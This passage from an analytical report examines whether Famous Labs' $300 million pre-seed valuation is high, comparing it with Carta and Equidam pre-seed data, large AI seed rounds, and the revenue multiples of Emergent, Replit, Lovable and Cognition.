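The percentages don't apply directly to Famous Labs, because this was apparently its first round, while the average unicorn in the sample had raised seven. The effect could be larger for a young company, because it has few or no earlier preferred shares with competing claims, and because it is less likely to go public, so the protection in a sale matters more often. If Famous Labs sold ordinary preferred shares and the headline valuation was 30% to 44% too high, as in the example with investments of $100 million and $10 million, the fair value would be between $208 million and $231 million. This is only an illustration, as the terms are unknown.

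SAFEs are a different instrument, but similar reasoning applies. Before the next round, the SAFE investor also holds a claim worth the larger of the original investment and a fixed share of the company, provided the company survives to hold that round. This claim is worth more than the fixed share alone, so treating a $300 million cap as the value of the whole company probably overstates that value too.

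### Compared with other pre-seed rounds

Carta has the best data on ordinary pre-seed valuations. *State of Pre-Seed 2025 in review* (Shad, 2026) reports that US start-ups on Carta raised $10.4 billion through 50,316 SAFEs and convertible notes in 2025. The median valuation cap on post-money SAFEs was around $10 million.

A fairer comparison is with larger deals. In the second quarter of 2026, the median cap on SAFEs above $2.5 million was $35 million, up 40% in a year, and the 75th percentile was close to $60 million. Shad reports that the 90th percentile could reach $100 million, which he links to enthusiasm for AI. Here is how $300 million compares:

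| Benchmark | Valuation or cap | $300 million as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Median post-money SAFE, 2025 | about $10 million | 30 |
| Median SAFE above $2.5 million, Q2 2026 | $35 million | 8.6 |
| 75th percentile of the same group | nearly $60 million | 5 |
| 90th percentile of the same group | up to $100 million | 3 |

Shad counted more than 11,500 SAFEs and notes in that quarter, but few pre-seed deals exceed $2.5 million, so the percentiles for large SAFEs come from a much smaller group. The data are also from a few months after Famous Labs' round, and caps had been rising, so the comparison for January would probably be slightly more extreme.

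Equidam's *Startup Valuation Delta* (2026) gives an even lower benchmark of around $5 million, from a data set of more than 3,000 valuations. Equidam, which sells valuation services, counts a company as pre-seed only if it has at most a basic first version of its product and no venture capital investors. Famous Labs already had products on sale, so it did not meet the first condition, though it may well have met the second.

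Some AI start-ups have raised money at valuations of $300 million or more without a product. Elorian, founded by the former Google DeepMind researcher Andrew Dai and the former Apple researcher Yinfei Yang, is developing AI that understands images better. In April 2026 it announced $55 million in funding at a $300 million valuation, according to Bloomberg's *Former DeepMind Researchers Bet on Visual AI With New Startup* (2026). If that valuation is post-money, the investors got about 18% of the company. They included the chip maker Nvidia and the AI researcher Jeff Dean, according to StartupIntros' *Elorian* (2026).

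Valuations in the largest early rounds are even higher. Inferact, whose founders created vLLM, open-source software for running AI models, raised a $150 million seed round at an $800 million valuation. Cooley (2026), a law firm that advised on the deal, announced it on 22 January, the same week as Famous Labs' announcement. The research lab Flapping Airplanes raised a $180 million seed round the same month. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that by October the lab was worth $6 billion, four times its January valuation, and still had nothing on sale.

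A very young AI company could be valued at $300 million in 2026, but these examples don't show that this was normal for a company like Famous Labs. Investors in Elorian, Inferact and Flapping Airplanes were mostly betting on researchers with rare expertise, and they put at least $55 million into each round. The case for Famous Labs' valuation rests on its sales, and its investors may have put in far less.

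### Compared with other AI companies' revenue

A revenue multiple is the valuation divided by yearly revenue. For Famous Labs, $300 million divided by $32 million is 9.4. The table sets this beside four companies that sell AI tools for making software:

| Company | Latest round used here | Valuation | Yearly revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent | January 2026, Series B | about $300 million | over $50 million | about 6 |
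| Famous Labs | January 2026, pre-seed | $300 million | $32 million | 9.4 |
| Replit | March 2026, Series D | $9 billion | $525 million (April estimate) | 17 |
| Lovable | August 2026, Series C | $13.3 billion | nearly $600 million | about 22 |
| Cognition | December 2026 | $78 billion | over $1.4 billion | about 56 |

Emergent is by far the closest comparison, because its customers also describe an app in ordinary language and get working software. It announced its $70 million round on 20 January, in the same week as Famous Labs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Emergent triples valuation in $70M funding round* (2026). Emergent said it had more than $50 million in ARR seven months after launch and expected to double that by April.

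At Emergent's revenue multiple, Famous Labs would have been worth at most about $190 million, rather than $300 million. The difference is probably bigger, because Emergent reported recurring revenue and Famous Labs reported a run rate that may include one-off sales. Emergent's valuation is also better evidence of what investors thought. Outlook Business' *Emergent Raises $70Mn from Khosla Ventures & SoftBank Vision Fund 2* describes Emergent's $300 million valuation as post-money, so the investors bought about 23% of the company for $70 million.

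Investors who bought into Emergent in January did very well on paper. In July, Emergent (2026) announced another $130 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. That was 15 times the revenue of about $100 million in Sacra's profile of the company, though revenue may have been higher by then, which would make the multiple lower. January's 6 times revenue turned out to be cheap for Emergent, and 9.4 times could prove cheap for Famous Labs if it grew similarly.

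Growth is the main reason that investors pay such different multiples. Replit, for example, was once the same size as Famous Labs. Its annualized revenue rose from $2 million in August 2024 to more than $32 million in February 2025 and $144 million in July 2025, according to Muppidi in *Replit’s Margins Illustrate the High Costs of Coding Agents*. If Famous Labs had grown that fast after January, its $300 million valuation would have been only about twice its annualized revenue by June. If its revenue hasn't grown since January, the valuation is still 9.4 times revenue.

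Replit's own multiple depends heavily on the date of the revenue figure. In *Replit passes $500M/year*, Asplund (2026) estimated its annualized revenue at $300 million at the end of 2025 and $525 million in April 2026. The $9 billion valuation is 30 times the December figure and 17 times the April figure, and Asplund gives a multiple of 19 for March, when the round took place. Georgian, the investment firm that led the round, wrote that Replit expected $1 billion in ARR by the end of 2026. Replit's investors paid 9 times that forecast, slightly less than the multiple for Famous Labs on the revenue it already claimed. Georgian has an interest in an optimistic forecast, but buyers of fast-growing companies do generally pay for future revenue.

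The customers differ too. Lovable's app builder is much like Famous.ai, but people at two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, use it, its co-founder told a conference in September (Constantin, 2026, *Now you can have an agent navigate it*). Cognition sells its coding agent, Devin, to large companies such as Nvidia and Citigroup, and its run rate rose from $900 million in September to more than $1.4 billion in December (Stanciuc, 2026, *Cognition raises over $3B at a $78B valuation*). By contrast, about 70% of Emergent's users have no coding experience, and nearly 40% are small businesses. Sacra puts Emergent's revenue at about $667 a year for each of its 150,000 paying customers. At that rate, Famous Labs would need about 48,000 paying customers to reach $32 million a year.

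The multiples therefore rise with the size of the customers, as one would expect if investors think large companies are less likely to cancel. There is little direct evidence on retention at these companies. *Replit Stays Independent with 300% NRR and Secure AI Coding*, an unsigned summary of remarks by Replit's chief executive, gives net revenue retention of up to 300%, meaning that some groups of customers spent three times as much as a year earlier, even after cancellations. The "up to" suggests that this is the best case, and Famous Labs has published no retention data to compare it with.

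The valuations in the table are hard to compare because prices rose during 2026. Cognition's round that December is a poor guide to what investors would have paid in January. Lovable's previous round, which valued it at $6.6 billion in December 2025, is closer in time. *Still day zero* (Dina, 2026) described Lovable's revenue as tripling while its valuation doubled. If revenue was about $200 million in December 2025, the valuation was roughly 33 times revenue. That would mean investors paid 6 to 33 times revenue for app builders within about a month of Famous Labs' round.

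A larger problem with the comparison is that news outlets mostly cover successful start-ups. A start-up with $32 million in revenue and slowing sales might have failed to raise money at any price, and then it wouldn't appear in the table. The table therefore doesn't show that Famous Labs was cheap next to the average AI company of its size, even though it looks cheap next to Lovable. Most of the revenue figures are also the companies' own claims or outside estimates, as is usual for private companies.

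### Why the two comparisons disagree

Most pre-seed companies have little or no revenue. One with a $10 million valuation cap and $50,000 in yearly sales is priced at 200 times its revenue, which investors accept because they are paying for what it might become. Famous Labs claims the revenue of a much later-stage company, so its valuation looks modest next to those of successful companies that have already raised several rounds, even though it looks high for a company at the pre-seed stage.

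The best-supported explanation is that people use the label loosely. Emergent raised money at about the same valuation in the same week and called the round a Series B. StartupIntros calls Elorian's round a seed round, while AInauten News' *How a former DeepMind researcher raised at a $300M pre-seed valuation* (2026) lists a TechCrunch article from July with "pre-seed" in the title. Unto Labs, a blockchain start-up, announced a pre-seed and a seed round together, with a different lead investor for each, according to Fortune (2025). If Famous Labs used SAFEs, its round would count as pre-seed in Carta's reports, which define the stage by the instrument rather than the company's progress. The label also matches the stage at which Impellent usually invests.

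This was also quite likely the first outside round of a company that was already making sales. Startup Intros lists no earlier round, and Deal.ai has reportedly been in business since 2022. A late first round would explain both the pre-seed label and a valuation that is high for that stage, but Startup Intros is a weak source, and small early investments often go unreported.

These two explanations account for the high price relative to other pre-seed rounds, but not for why the revenue multiple is below those of Replit, Lovable and Cognition. Doubts about customer retention could explain the lower multiple, since Famous.ai's public plans are mostly cheap subscriptions and customers of cheap AI products tend to leave quickly. Emergent's low multiple in January is consistent with this, as it has similar customers. But neither Famous Labs nor Impellent has said that retention affected the price,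 and Emergent's multiple later rose without any obvious change in its type of customer.

The SEC's pending case against Mehr could also have lowered the price. The timing fits, and at least one investor probably asked for something in return for the risk. However, there is no direct evidence of a discount, and Famous Labs' multiple could be this low without one, since Emergent's was even lower. If investors asked for stronger protection instead of a lower price because of the suit, the $300 million is a less reliable measure of the company's value.

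Famous Labs may not be valued at a discount, because its multiple of 9.4 depends on the quality of the $32 million in revenue. If only $15 million of that recurs, the valuation is 20 times recurring revenue, close to Lovable's multiple. If all $32 million recurs but customers leave as fast as Poyar found for AI products under $50 a month, Famous Labs would collect about $17.8 million over the next year without new customers, and the valuation would be about 17 times that.
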